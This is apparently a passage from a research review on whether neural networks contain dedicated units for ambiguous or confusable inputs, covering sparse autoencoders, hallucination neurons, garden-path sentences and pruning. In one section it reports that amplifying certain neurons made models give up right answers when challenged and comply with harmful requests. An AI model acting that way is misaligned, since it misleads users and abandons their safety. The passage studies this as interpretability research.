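To find such images, Hamblin and colleagues multiplied each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature with respect to that activation. The products approximately add up to the feature's activation, so positive products can be read as evidence for the feature and negative ones as evidence against it. They applied this method to a channel in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to curves at a particular angle. In some images, a curve in one place excited the channel and a differently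 angled curve elsewhere inhibited it. In others, excitation and inhibition came from the same spot. Without the negative weights, the channel would have responded wrongly to these images.

Cancelling evidence loses information, as in the bat example, where a network stored only *a* − *b*. The curve channel's activation was near zero both for patches of plain colour and for images with strong but balanced evidence. To tell these apart, a network has to use other units, and a general unit for doubt could help.

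Superposition complicates the interpretation. When features share space, inhibitory weights may be needed to cancel interference from features unrelated to the one being studied. Hamblin and colleagues point out that this cancellation produces the same pattern of large positive and negative contributions, even if the image contains no real evidence for or against that feature.

A feature can also be active on confusable inputs without helping to separate them. Suppose a latent in a bird classifier is active on gulls, terns and similar seabirds, and adds 3 to the score of each. This helps rule out sparrows but doesn't change the gap between the "gull" and "tern" scores. The classifier has to use some other feature, such as a forked tail, to separate those two. A researcher who searched for latents that are active on gull-like birds would find the shared seabird latent and could easily mistake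 it for a unit that resolves the confusion.

### Two readings of one sentence

The most detailed evidence from language models concerns sentences that are ambiguous until a later word shows which reading is right. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. Linguists call a sentence like this a garden-path sentence when it leads the reader towards one structure but turns out to have another.

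In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for the latents that determine which of the two continuations is favored by Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They estimated how much switching off each latent would change the gap between the two continuations' probabilities, and kept the latents with the largest effects. This gave 65 latents for sentences like the one about the politician, and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there or continue with "was".

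Many of the latents in early layers responded to single words, such as "the". In later layers, some responded to the objects of verbs, some to the subjects of clauses, and some to places where a subordinate clause could end. These are ordinary features of grammar. The sentences that strongly activate these latents include unremarkable ones about Canadian politics and a video game.

Latents for both readings were active at once. In each type of sentence, on average, more than half of the latents favouring the misleading reading were active, and so were more than half of those favouring the other reading. So the model can't simply have activated one group for some sentences and the other group for the rest. Probes trained to predict grammatical structure also gave some probability to both readings in every layer but the last, where the probes were unreliable.

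Hanna and Mueller then changed the balance directly. In the politician sentences, they switched off the object latents, strongly activated the subject latents and adjusted those for the ends of clauses. This shifted the model's preference from the comma to "was". The opposite change reversed its preference in the guitarist sentences, while the same intervention on random latents had no effect. This is good causal evidence that ordinary grammatical features can settle an ambiguous case through their combined effect.

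But the latents they examined are far from the whole mechanism. Hanna and Mueller measured how well each set reproduced the model's preference on its own, where a score of 1 is a perfect match. The guitarist set scored 0.20 and the politician set 3.48, so the omitted latents must on balance strengthen the preference in the guitarist case and weaken it in the politician case. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of latents. That fits the idea that the decision is spread over ordinary features, although the unexamined latents could still include a few special units.

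The search could also have missed a general unit for doubt. It ranked latents by their effect on the difference between two probabilities, so it favoured latents that support one reading over the other. A unit that responded to the conflict without supporting either reading might have ranked low. Hanna and Mueller make a related distinction between representing two readings and recognising that there are two, and leave open whether language models do the latter.

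### Is there a repair mechanism?

A network that first misreads a sentence might have special machinery to correct the mistake. Hanna and Mueller looked for this machinery by asking models follow-up questions. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" should be no, because somebody else fed the boy. Pythia-70M couldn't do the task, so they used Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters and got 71% to 83% of such questions right.

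The latents that influenced the model's answers had almost no overlap with those that had influenced its choice between the two continuations. Changing the earlier grammatical latents made little difference to accuracy. The latents that most influenced the answers weren't new grammatical ones either, and many just promoted "yes" or "no". Some of those promoting "yes" were active on phrases such as "Of course". Hanna and Mueller found no sign that the model repaired its first reading or worked out the grammar afresh, though they couldn't rule out either possibility.

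A later result suggests that single latents misrepresent how models resolve these sentences. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers first take "the old man" as a phrase. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) grouped the words of such sentences by the similarity of their latents in Gemma-2-2B. With standard sparse autoencoders, the groups followed the misleading reading. They then trained a different kind of autoencoder, which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier words and a part that is new. Groups based on the predictable part matched the correct reading.

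The information needed for the correct reading therefore seems to be present, but spread across the context, where standard autoencoders don't capture it. The hidden state at "man" can't reflect "the boat", which comes later, so any correction has to appear in the hidden states of later words. However, the comparison measures similarity between activations, so it doesn't show that the model uses this information to predict the next word.

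People do seem to have a separate process for such sentences. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) starts from an experiment with sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef". Readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on the three words that settle the structure than when the sentence was unambiguous from the start. GPT-2 also assigns these words a lower probability in the ambiguous version. The difference is about 4 bits, so their combined probability is about 16 times lower. In ordinary text, each bit adds about 2 milliseconds to reading time, so the lower probability accounts for only about 8 of the 300 milliseconds.

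Timkey and colleagues tested whether people are slower because they keep fewer readings in mind. They used networks that build explicit grammatical structures and limited them to between 1 and 1,000 structures at a time. Tighter limits mostly increased the predicted delay, but the delay remained far too small, even when they removed every structure with the correct reading. They suggest that people go back and reanalyse the sentence. This is evidence for a special process in human readers, but the work on Gemma-2-2B has so far found no counterpart in a language model.

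### Rival features

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, looked more broadly for competition between features in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. The model answered short factual questions from the PopQA dataset 20 times each, and Harshavardhan measured how much the first words of the answers varied. The study labeled 200 questions with highly varied answers "ambiguous" and 200 with more consistent answers "unambiguous".

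Harshavardhan then calculated how the activations of up to 300 latents in each of 13 layers correlated across the questions in a group. Two latents count as rivals if one tends to be active when the other isn't. Rivalry was significantly stronger for the varied questions in only two layers, 0 and 12.

The labels are unreliable because answers also vary when the model hasn't learned the fact. The split may also have sorted the questions by type, since answers that name a sport have fewer possible first words than answers that name an author. Latents for different types of question would be negatively correlated because they rarely apply to the same question, even if neither suppresses the other. A difference as early as layer 0 fits this explanation better than it fits a conflict between possible answers.

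The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. For layer 0, Harshavardhan reports a p-value of 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶, but the test compares up to 44,850 pairwise correlations between latents as if they were independent. The correlations in each group all come from the same 200 questions, and each latent appears in hundreds of pairs.

To test for a causal effect, Harshavardhan steered the model along the difference between the directions of two rival latents. A small push changed 20% of the model's outputs, compared with 14% for a random direction, and the rival direction had the larger effect for 15 of 20 pairs. The steering was done in layer 10, which had the largest gap in the rivalry score but no significant difference between the groups. Random directions are also a weak control, since any direction the model uses is likely to affect its output more than one it doesn't. Comparing against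 the difference between two latents that aren't rivals would better test whether rivalry matters.

Finally, Harshavardhan used a related score to predict whether the model's answers were right. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The rivalry score reached 0.689, while the probability the model gave its top token reached 0.808. Rivalry may therefore carry some information about uncertainty, but less than the simpler top-token probability. The study gives the third view only slight support because the effects were small and it tested one model on one dataset.

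### A signal that no single latent carries

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that such signals are spread out. The researchers gave 11 language models questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions, each paired with a right or wrong answer. They then used probes on the models' hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. These inputs are confusable rather than ambiguous, with tempting wrong answers such as Sydney for the capital of Australia.

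The probes reached an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.97, but every latent from existing sparse autoencoders explained less than 6% of the variance on its own. Someone inspecting latents one at a time would therefore see little of a signal that a probe can easily detect.

A signal spread over many latents can still be simple. Cho and colleagues found that probes needed only two to eight dimensions and got worse with more. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. Within the best few dimensions, a simple rule did about as well as a trained probe. The rule checked whether a hidden state was closer to the average for right answers or the average for wrong ones.

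This result fits the second view almost as well as the third. The signal could be the combined effect of many ordinary features, or one general feature for "this is probably wrong" that the autoencoders split across many latents. Cho and colleagues don't identify what the dimensions represent. Steering along the signal's direction changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, so the direction has some influence on behaviour. When they erased the signal, detection fell to chance, which shows where the information is but not how the model uses it.

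### Room for special units

Supporters of the other two views can accept most of this evidence. Their main reply is that a signal can be spread over many features while special units handle a few cases those features get wrong. In the toy classifier, wings and fur determine the answer for nearly every input, and the conflict unit changes it for fewer than 4% of them.

Measures that average over all inputs can easily miss such a unit. Suppose half of a set of answers are wrong, and a latent is active on 5% of the answers, all of them wrong. It explains only 5.3% of the variance in whether answers are right, or 1% if it is active on 1% of the answers. If Cho and colleagues report this kind of variance, their limit of 6% rules out a single latent that covers most errors, but still allows dozens of rarely active ones that each detect a particular mistake perfectly.

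Different mechanisms can also exist in closely related models. The Pythia family has ordinary grammatical latents that resolve garden-path sentences, a small group of neurons with unusual influence on rare words, and neurons that adjust the model's confidence. These findings are compatible because they concern different inputs and different effects on the output.

By replying this way, though, supporters of special units concede all the close cases that ordinary features get right. The garden-path sentences are truly ambiguous, and changing the balance of ordinary features was enough to reverse the model's choice. To show that a special unit also contributes, supporters would have to find close cases that the model still gets right and that changes to the ordinary features can't explain.

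## Is a unit found by a probe or an autoencoder really part of the network?

A search for dedicated units would start with inputs on which the network's two highest-scoring answers almost tie. In a language model, many near-ties have nothing to do with difficulty. After "The house was very", the words "big" and "large" may get almost equal scores, although the sentence has only one meaning. The researcher therefore has to sort the near-ties into ambiguous inputs, confusable inputs and choices between synonyms. The researcher also has to find some ambiguous inputs another way, because a model may score one reading far above the other.

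Each hard input then needs a clear partner on the same topic, of the same length and with equally common words. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" can be paired with "What is the capital of Armenia?". If the ambiguous questions are mostly about sport and the clear ones aren't, a unit for sport will look like a unit for ambiguity. If the questions differ in length, the search can pick out a coordinate that measures length, as may have happened with the "ambiguity-encoding neurons". Word frequency matters because some neurons respond to rare words in general. "Armenia" is probably rarer than "Georgia", so to balance this, the ambiguous question should contain the rarer word in other pairs.

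The researcher next uses half of the pairs to rank the units by how much their average activation differs between the hard inputs and their partners, then uses the other half to check the ranking. Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google, has 348,160 neurons in its feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. If none of these neurons were related to ambiguity and each had a 0.1% chance of passing by luck, about 350 would still pass.

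The last step is to ablate and steer the top-ranked units on both members of each pair. Switching off almost any unit will change more answers on near-ties than on clear inputs, because a small shift is enough to change the answer. The channel search on mislabelled images had the same problem. To avoid it, the researcher can measure how much the gap between the top two answers shifts instead of counting changed answers, and also needs to compare the chosen units with random units from the same layer that are active as often and disturb the hidden state as much. In the steering test, activating a real ambiguity unit on the Armenia question should make the model hedge or ask which Armenia the user means.

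### Ten activations, and right 15% of the time

A feature that is active on one token in a million appears about 10 times in 10 million tokens, though by chance the count could be 4 or 17. If nine of ten activations fall on ambiguous inputs, the true share could still be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Setting half of the data aside for checking leaves only five activations in each half. The ten activations may also amount to fewer than ten independent observations, because a rare name often occurs several times in one document.

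Automatic labelling has the same difficulty. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each autoencoder latent from 15 passages drawn from 2 million tokens of text. A latent active on one token in a million would be active about twice in that text.

The other obstacle is that hard inputs are uncommon. Suppose a unit is active on 90% of ambiguous inputs and 5% of clear ones. In a test set with equal numbers of both, about 95% of its activations are on ambiguous inputs. But suppose only 1% of ordinary inputs are ambiguous. Among 10,000 inputs, the unit is then active on 90 of the 100 ambiguous ones and 495 of the 9,900 clear ones, so only about 15% of its activations are on ambiguous inputs.

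The network might still use such a unit as a weak hint, but the unit isn't dedicated to ambiguous inputs, because it is active mainly on clear ones. For 90% of its activations to be on ambiguous inputs, it could be active on only about 10 of the 9,900 clear inputs, or 0.1%. A test with 1,000 clear questions can barely measure a rate that low, since the unit would be active on about one of them on average.

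### Neurons that predict false answers

Hallucination neurons are a good test case, because one team claimed to have found a very small set of units and others soon checked the claim. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked language models trivia questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each feed-forward neuron, they then measured

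size of the neuron's output / size of the whole layer's output,

averaged over the tokens of the answer. A probe learned to predict false answers from these numbers. Its training penalised the sum of the absolute weights, which drives most weights to exactly zero, and the neurons left with positive weights became the "H-neurons".

In six models, these H-neurons made up 0.001% to 0.035% of all neurons. Gemma 3 4B had about 35 of them. On new trivia questions, split evenly between right and wrong answers, the probes were 70% to 84% accurate. Probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons were 56% to 68% accurate, so some of the signal is available almost anywhere in the network. The H-neurons mostly also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about invented things, but in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on invented things was 43%, worse than guessing.

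Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (describing a cat's feathers, for example), follow a misleading passage, give up a right answer when challenged, or comply with a harmful request. The trend wasn't always smooth. Gemma 3 4B gave in to challenges more often and then less often as the factor rose. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode over-compliance, a general tendency to give users what they ask for.

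If that is right, the neurons are closer to the general units of the second view than to units for particular hard inputs, but they promote an answer, whereas doubt would hold it back. Gao and colleagues also kept only questions that the model consistently got right or consistently got wrong, so their neurons distinguish reliable knowledge from reliable error. This left out the cases of most interest here, because a question that a model gets right in five tries out of ten is probably close to a boundary.

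The lack of general damage is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gao and colleagues set the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the chosen neurons suppressed. This favored neurons the model could do without on that test.

### Stand-ins for a larger group

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (September 2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used three sets of questions: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions that people typed into a search engine). The probes again predicted false answers. In Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.97 on BioASQ with eight and 0.63 on NQ-Open with four.

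Cavus and colleagues then asked whether the probe had picked out these neurons for a reason. The probe's penalty on the sum of absolute weights gives reason to doubt it. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on their shared signal. The penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets 0.5, so small accidents in the data determine which neuron the probe keeps. A penalty on squared weights would be 1 for a single neuron and 0.5 for an even split, so a probe with that penalty would spread the weight over both.

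This suggests three checks: looking for unselected neurons that behave like the selected ones, repeating the selection on resampled data, and comparing the selected neurons with the top neurons of a probe that penalises squared weights. The table gives the results for Gemma. The TriviaQA column has ten neurons because it comes from a separate run.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
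| Neurons selected | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average overlap between resampled selections | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share also ranked highly with squared weights | 10% | 25% | 0% |

The overlap is the number of neurons that two selections share divided by the number of different neurons in both. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share six or seven neurons. So the selection isn't random, but many of the selected neurons stand in for larger groups that carry much the same signal. A correlation of 0.7 may be common in such a large set, so it would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons also correlate that strongly with at least one of the other 348,000.

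No neuron appeared in the lists for all three question sets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, where about 0.0002 would be expected by chance, while BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. One of the four, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma. The probes transferred better than expected from the overlap between the lists. The probe trained on TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.87 on BioASQ and 0.72 on NQ-Open, which suggests that all three sets share a signal that different neurons can represent.

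Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, reached a more negative conclusion about transfer. They trained similar probes in five models on six kinds of task, including legal questions, moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on the task they were trained on and 0.56 on the others. They infer that each field has its own population of hallucination neurons, which would fit the first view. But the tasks differ in more than subject. Some offer fixed choices while others ask for free answers, and misjudging the tone of a financial headline is an error but hardly an invented fact. A probe that uses some neurons as stand-ins for a group can also fail on a new task because those neurons no longer track the rest of the group.

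Cavus and colleagues found only small effects when they changed the activity of the hallucination neurons. Switching off the nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large. MedGemma's accuracy on BioASQ fell from 48.6% to 47.7% with the hallucination neurons switched off, but rose to 50.4% with random neurons switched off. Doubling the hallucination neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly in both models.

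Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons have a causal effect as a group, and the results support a weak version of this claim. But if the neurons were a main cause of false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. The experiment also measured accuracy over all questions, so it can't show whether the harm fell on the hard ones. Cavus and colleagues note that they didn't test for damage to the model's general abilities or ablate any neuron on its own. Ablating one neuron might do little even if the whole group were essential, because closely related neurons would still be active.

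### How autoencoders mishandle rare features

Autoencoders avoid the problem of choosing among single neurons, but their latents depend on what the autoencoder managed to learn, and it sees few examples of a rare feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* found a cluster of extremely rare latents that human readers couldn't interpret. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives one reason why rare features are learned slowly. For an isolated feature that is active with probability ρ, the average gradient on its decoder direction is multiplied by ρ. With the same error, a feature active on one token in a million therefore gets an average gradient 1,000 times smaller than a feature active on one token in a thousand. The paper's method divides out this factor.

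Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how many features autoencoders miss by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features. The most common feature was active on about one example in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. The best type recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

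Frequency explains part of this. The most common 8% of the features account for about 55% of all activations, while the rarest half account for less than 1%, so an autoencoder that ignored the rarest half would have almost the same loss. But when Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder still recovered almost none of them, and the fourth recovered 99.9%.

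Researchers have tried to reach rarer features by building larger autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues found latents for some rarer concepts this way in 2024, when they scaled the method up to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) uses less compute by training the autoencoder on text from one narrow field and balancing common and rare concepts more evenly. These autoencoders captured more of the rare concepts than standard ones did. The same could be done for ambiguity. If half of the training questions were ambiguous instead of 1%, a latent for ambiguity would get 50 times as many examples. Researchers would then have to measure how often it activates on ordinary text, since the special training set would make it look common.

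### Splitting and absorption

Even with enough examples, the sparsity penalty can cause feature splitting, in which one broad feature of the network becomes several narrow latents in the autoencoder. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with no latent left for punctuation as a whole. A general feature for doubt could split in the same way into doubt about sport, doubt about dates and doubt about place names. A researcher would then see many rare units for particular hard cases, as the first view predicts, even though the network had only one general feature. Larger autoencoders tend to split features more, so the evidence for the first view could grow just because the autoencoder was larger.

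In feature absorption, a general latent remains but doesn't activate on some inputs that a more specific latent covers. Jin and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that may fail to activate on "short" because a separate latent for that word already includes the information about its first letter. Both common kinds of sparsity rule encourage this. One kind penalizes total activation. If the letter and the word each have strength 1 and lie at right angles, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while one latent along the combined direction has √2, or about 1.41. The other kind allows a fixed number of active latents, so using one latent instead of two frees the other to represent something else.

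Absorption would make ablation results misleading in two ways. If a latent for Georgia had absorbed the doubt, removing a general latent for doubt would seem harmless on the Georgia question. Removing the Georgia latent would also remove the doubt, so that latent would look like a dedicated unit for the question.

In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, Jin and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 19% for a standard autoencoder, averaged over five training runs. Adding a penalty on latents with similar directions reduced the rate to 7%. The standard autoencoder's rate was 15% in Llama-3-8B but below 1% in Qwen3-8B, so a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

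Absorption was no more frequent for rare features than for common ones. Across latents for the 26 letters, the absorption rate rose slightly with frequency, and it was below 10% for Q, J and X. But words that start with J are far more common than a feature that appears once in a million tokens. The test also measures how often a general latent loses activations to a specific one, while the concern with a supposed dedicated unit is that the rare latent absorbs activations from a general one.

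Merging can go the other way too. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when an autoencoder does better to replace several specific latents with a single shared one. Let λ be the cost of each active latent, and suppose that k related features are active at once, each consisting of a shared part and a distinctive part of size α at right angles to the others. Using k latents costs kλ. One shared latent costs λ but loses the distinctive parts, which adds an error of kα². Sharing is cheaper when

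λ > α²k/(k − 1).

In simulations, the switch occurred within 15% of this value in all 30 conditions tested. Confusable classes have a small α because they closely resemble each other, and an ambiguous input that suggests two of them has k = 2. With α = 0.3, one shared latent gives a lower loss once λ exceeds 0.18. The autoencoder is then likely to drop the information that would show how the network tells the two classes apart.

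### Does the latent come back?

If a latent reflects the network, it should reappear when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

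The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Switching off unstable latents harmed the model's predictions less than switching off stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower frequency. Many of the unstable latents responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. With ten times as much training, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

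These figures are a reason not to trust a rare latent from a single autoencoder, but they don't show that rare features are unreal. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time, so the autoencoders may have been dividing a real, low-dimensional structure in different ways. Also, a rate of 0.18% is about one token in 550, which is far higher than the rate for the rarest latents.

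Stability also depends on what changes. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares latents before and after pruning, which removes some of a network's weights. Rare latents survived pruning far better than frequent ones.

A strict stability rule can discard meaningful latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Boltz-1, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Five latents in their sample responded to an amino acid only at sites with a particular function, such as binding zinc. A stability cut-off would have discarded four of them. One of these was active on 9 of the 23 occurrences of a short motif found in certain enzymes, a rate 114 times higher than for the same amino acid in general.

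Jedryszek and Crook treated each label as a prediction and checked it against a database of known sites. For the zinc latents, they compared only the amino acids that the label named, so a latent that responded to every histidine would have failed. That comparison has the same purpose as matching the Georgia question with the Armenia one. Such comparisons show that a latent tracks something real in the input, but not that the model uses the latent.

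Retraining can also favour frequently active latents because of how it selects which ones to keep. Martin-Linares and Ling retrained an autoencoder seven times, each time carrying over the latents with the most influence on the model's predictions, and ended with a core of 197 out of about 65,000. They scored each latent by the 99th percentile of its influence over sampled tokens. A latent active on fewer than 1% of those tokens would score zero, no matter how much it influenced predictions when it was active.

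### Labels that name a context

Researchers usually label a latent from the passages that activate it most, so the label describes when the latent is active and may be wrong about what the latent does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a latent in Qwen3-1.7B whose top passages were statements such as an AI's disclaimer about itself. When they steered strongly along its direction, the share of replies with disclaimers fell from 87.5% to zero. At half that strength, the model often took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. A latent labeled "ambiguous question" might likewise promote a question mark or the word "which" and have little to do with detecting a second reading.

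Steering one latent at a time can also miss effects that several have together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed against three latents in the same model. Pushing against any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but pushing against all three filled them with placeholder words. To check that this wasn't just due to a large disturbance, they tried random directions that distorted the hidden state by the same amount. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three latents and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions themselves reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third, so they are not a neutral baseline.

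### Latents from a network that has learned nothing

An autoencoder latent can be easy to interpret without reflecting anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, especially with larger models, the latents' labels predicted their activity about as well as they did for the trained models. This is probably because text itself contains many rare, distinct items. Even a random network turns each word into its own pattern of activations, and an autoencoder can find that pattern.

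In the trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider range of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. A rare latent for a single unusual word is therefore poor evidence of a special unit, since random models have such latents too. A latent that is active on ambiguous questions with no words in common would be much stronger evidence.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse test, with a trained network and partly random autoencoders. In one version, the latents' directors had to stay close to their random starting points. Such baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal autoencoders. For changing one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Stability across runs was a better guide to whether latents reflected what a network had learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on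 a randomised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had convincing labels.

### Tests for a claimed dedicated unit

- On inputs that played no part in its selection, the unit is more active on hard inputs than on clear ones with the same topic, length and word frequency.
- Most of its activations are on hard inputs when these are as uncommon as in ordinary data, and there are enough activations to be sure of it.
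- The unit, or the small group it belongs to, reappears with resampled data, a new random start and an autoencoder of a different size.
- The same search in a randomised copy of the network finds nothing comparable.
- Ablating the unit together with its close correlates harms hard inputs more than clear ones, and more than ablating random units that cause an equal disturbance.
- Steering at several strengths has the effect that the unit's label predicts, and the output stays coherent.

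## Does removing little-used parts harm only the hard cases?

If hard cases have their own units, removing those units should make the network worse at hard cases but not easy ones, and removing certain other units should do the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and look for it in patients. If one injury damages speech but leaves understanding intact, and another does the opposite, the two abilities probably depend on partly separate areas of the brain.

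The toy classifier seems to pass this test only because its hard case, the bat, is a mammal. The classifier outputs "bird" when *a* − *b* − 1.5*h* is above zero, where *a* is the evidence from wings, *b* the evidence from fur and *h* the conflict unit. Removing *h* makes it label the bat a bird but leaves the robin's score at +0.8. Removing *a* from the score, while *h* still receives it, lowers the robin's score to −0.1 and the bat's to −1.1, so the classifier mislabels the robin but still labels the bat correctly. However, without *a* in the score it labels every image a mammal, including the halfway image, a bird that was already close to the boundary, so a proper test needs hard cases from every class.

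In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), researchers switched off each hidden unit in turn in a network that repeats words. Some psychologists think that people use one route to repeat known words and another to assemble unfamiliar words from their sounds. Removing some units mainly increased errors on invented words, but no unit's removal mainly increased errors on real words, so the paper reports only a single dissociation. Removing one unit raised the error rate to as much as 80% on both real and invented words, because the network then stopped too early.

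### Hard cases fail first under any damage

Finding that damage harms hard cases more than easy ones is only half of a double dissociation. It isn't enough to show that the missing part is specialized for hard cases, because hard cases tend to have small margins. The channel search on mislabelled images had the same problem. Suppose some damage shifts margins by random amounts from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An input with a margin of 0.2 then flips to the wrong answer 42% of the time, and one with a margin of 3 only 0.13% of the time. The first input looks about 300 times as dependent on the missing part, although the damage affects both margins in the same way.

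If removing a unit changes many answers with a margin of 3 but few with a margin of 0.2, small margins can't explain the result. The unit must matter more to the easy inputs.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, put the objection in mathematical form. If pruning, the removal of many weights or units, moves the weights by a total distance d, the increase in a group's loss is at most

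Gd + ½Cd² + terms in d³ and above,

where G is the size of the group's average gradient and C is the largest curvature of its loss, meaning how sharply the slope changes as the weights move. For a classifier with two classes, the limit on C contains the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.248 at a margin of 0.2 and 0.045 at a margin of 3, so inputs near the boundary have more room to get worse.

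Heavy pruning of a network that sorted photographs of faces by ethnicity preserved accuracy for the largest group, which made up 42% of the data, but drastically reduced it for a group that made up 7%. The smaller group already had larger gradients and lower accuracy before pruning. The formula only sets an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that small margins caused the difference, but it shows that such a difference can arise without special units.

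Random damage of equal strength is again the natural control. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses a similar control, comparing intact models with models that lost either selected or random weights. Even with such a control, removing parts can put a network into states that never occurred in training. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) therefore treats these experiments as stress tests, which don't reveal what a component normally does.

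### The images that pruned networks label differently

Research on pruning and hard cases began with *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), in which Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ordinary networks on ImageNet and 30 more at each of several levels of pruning. They pruned the networks by gradually removing the smallest weights during training. For each test image, they compared the most common label among the 30 ordinary networks with the most common among the 30 pruned ones, and focused on the images where the two labels differed.

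Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but it changed the most common label for 5,136 of the 50,000 test images. To find out how such images differed from the rest, Hooker and colleagues had 85 people describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones pruning had affected.

| What people saw | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects, so that several labels might fit | 59.2% | 39.5% |
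| An object very similar to those in other classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |
| A wrong label, or too little information to find the right one | 20.1% | 8.9% |

The affected images therefore include both ambiguous inputs, such as a picture of a paddle and a canoe, and confusable ones, such as a rock crab that resembles a fiddler crab. One would expect this if pruning had removed capacity that the network reserved for hard cases.

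We would also expect this from small margins. The ordinary networks were only 39.8% accurate on the affected images, so these images were hard before any pruning. The method also picks out close calls between labels by design. Suppose that each network independently labels an image "canoe" with probability 60% and "paddle" with probability 40%. The most common label will differ between two sets of 30 such networks nearly a quarter of the time, even without pruning.

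The counts suggest that this effect is large. Storing the weights with half the usual precision left accuracy practically unchanged at 76.65% but produced 2,019 affected images. Removing 30% of the weights produced 1,819. Comparing two sets of 30 ordinary networks would show how many images change label by chance. The missing weights probably caused some of the 5,136 changes at 90% pruning, but this doesn't show that the weights belonged to special units. Hooker and colleagues removed individual weights from all over each network, and the networks could adapt as training continued.

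*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (2022) reports that pruning raises the training loss most on a small group of influential examples, some of them ambiguous or mislabelled, and that training a narrower network from the start has a similar effect. A narrower network has fewer weights of every kind, so the hard examples may simply be the first affected when total capacity is reduced.

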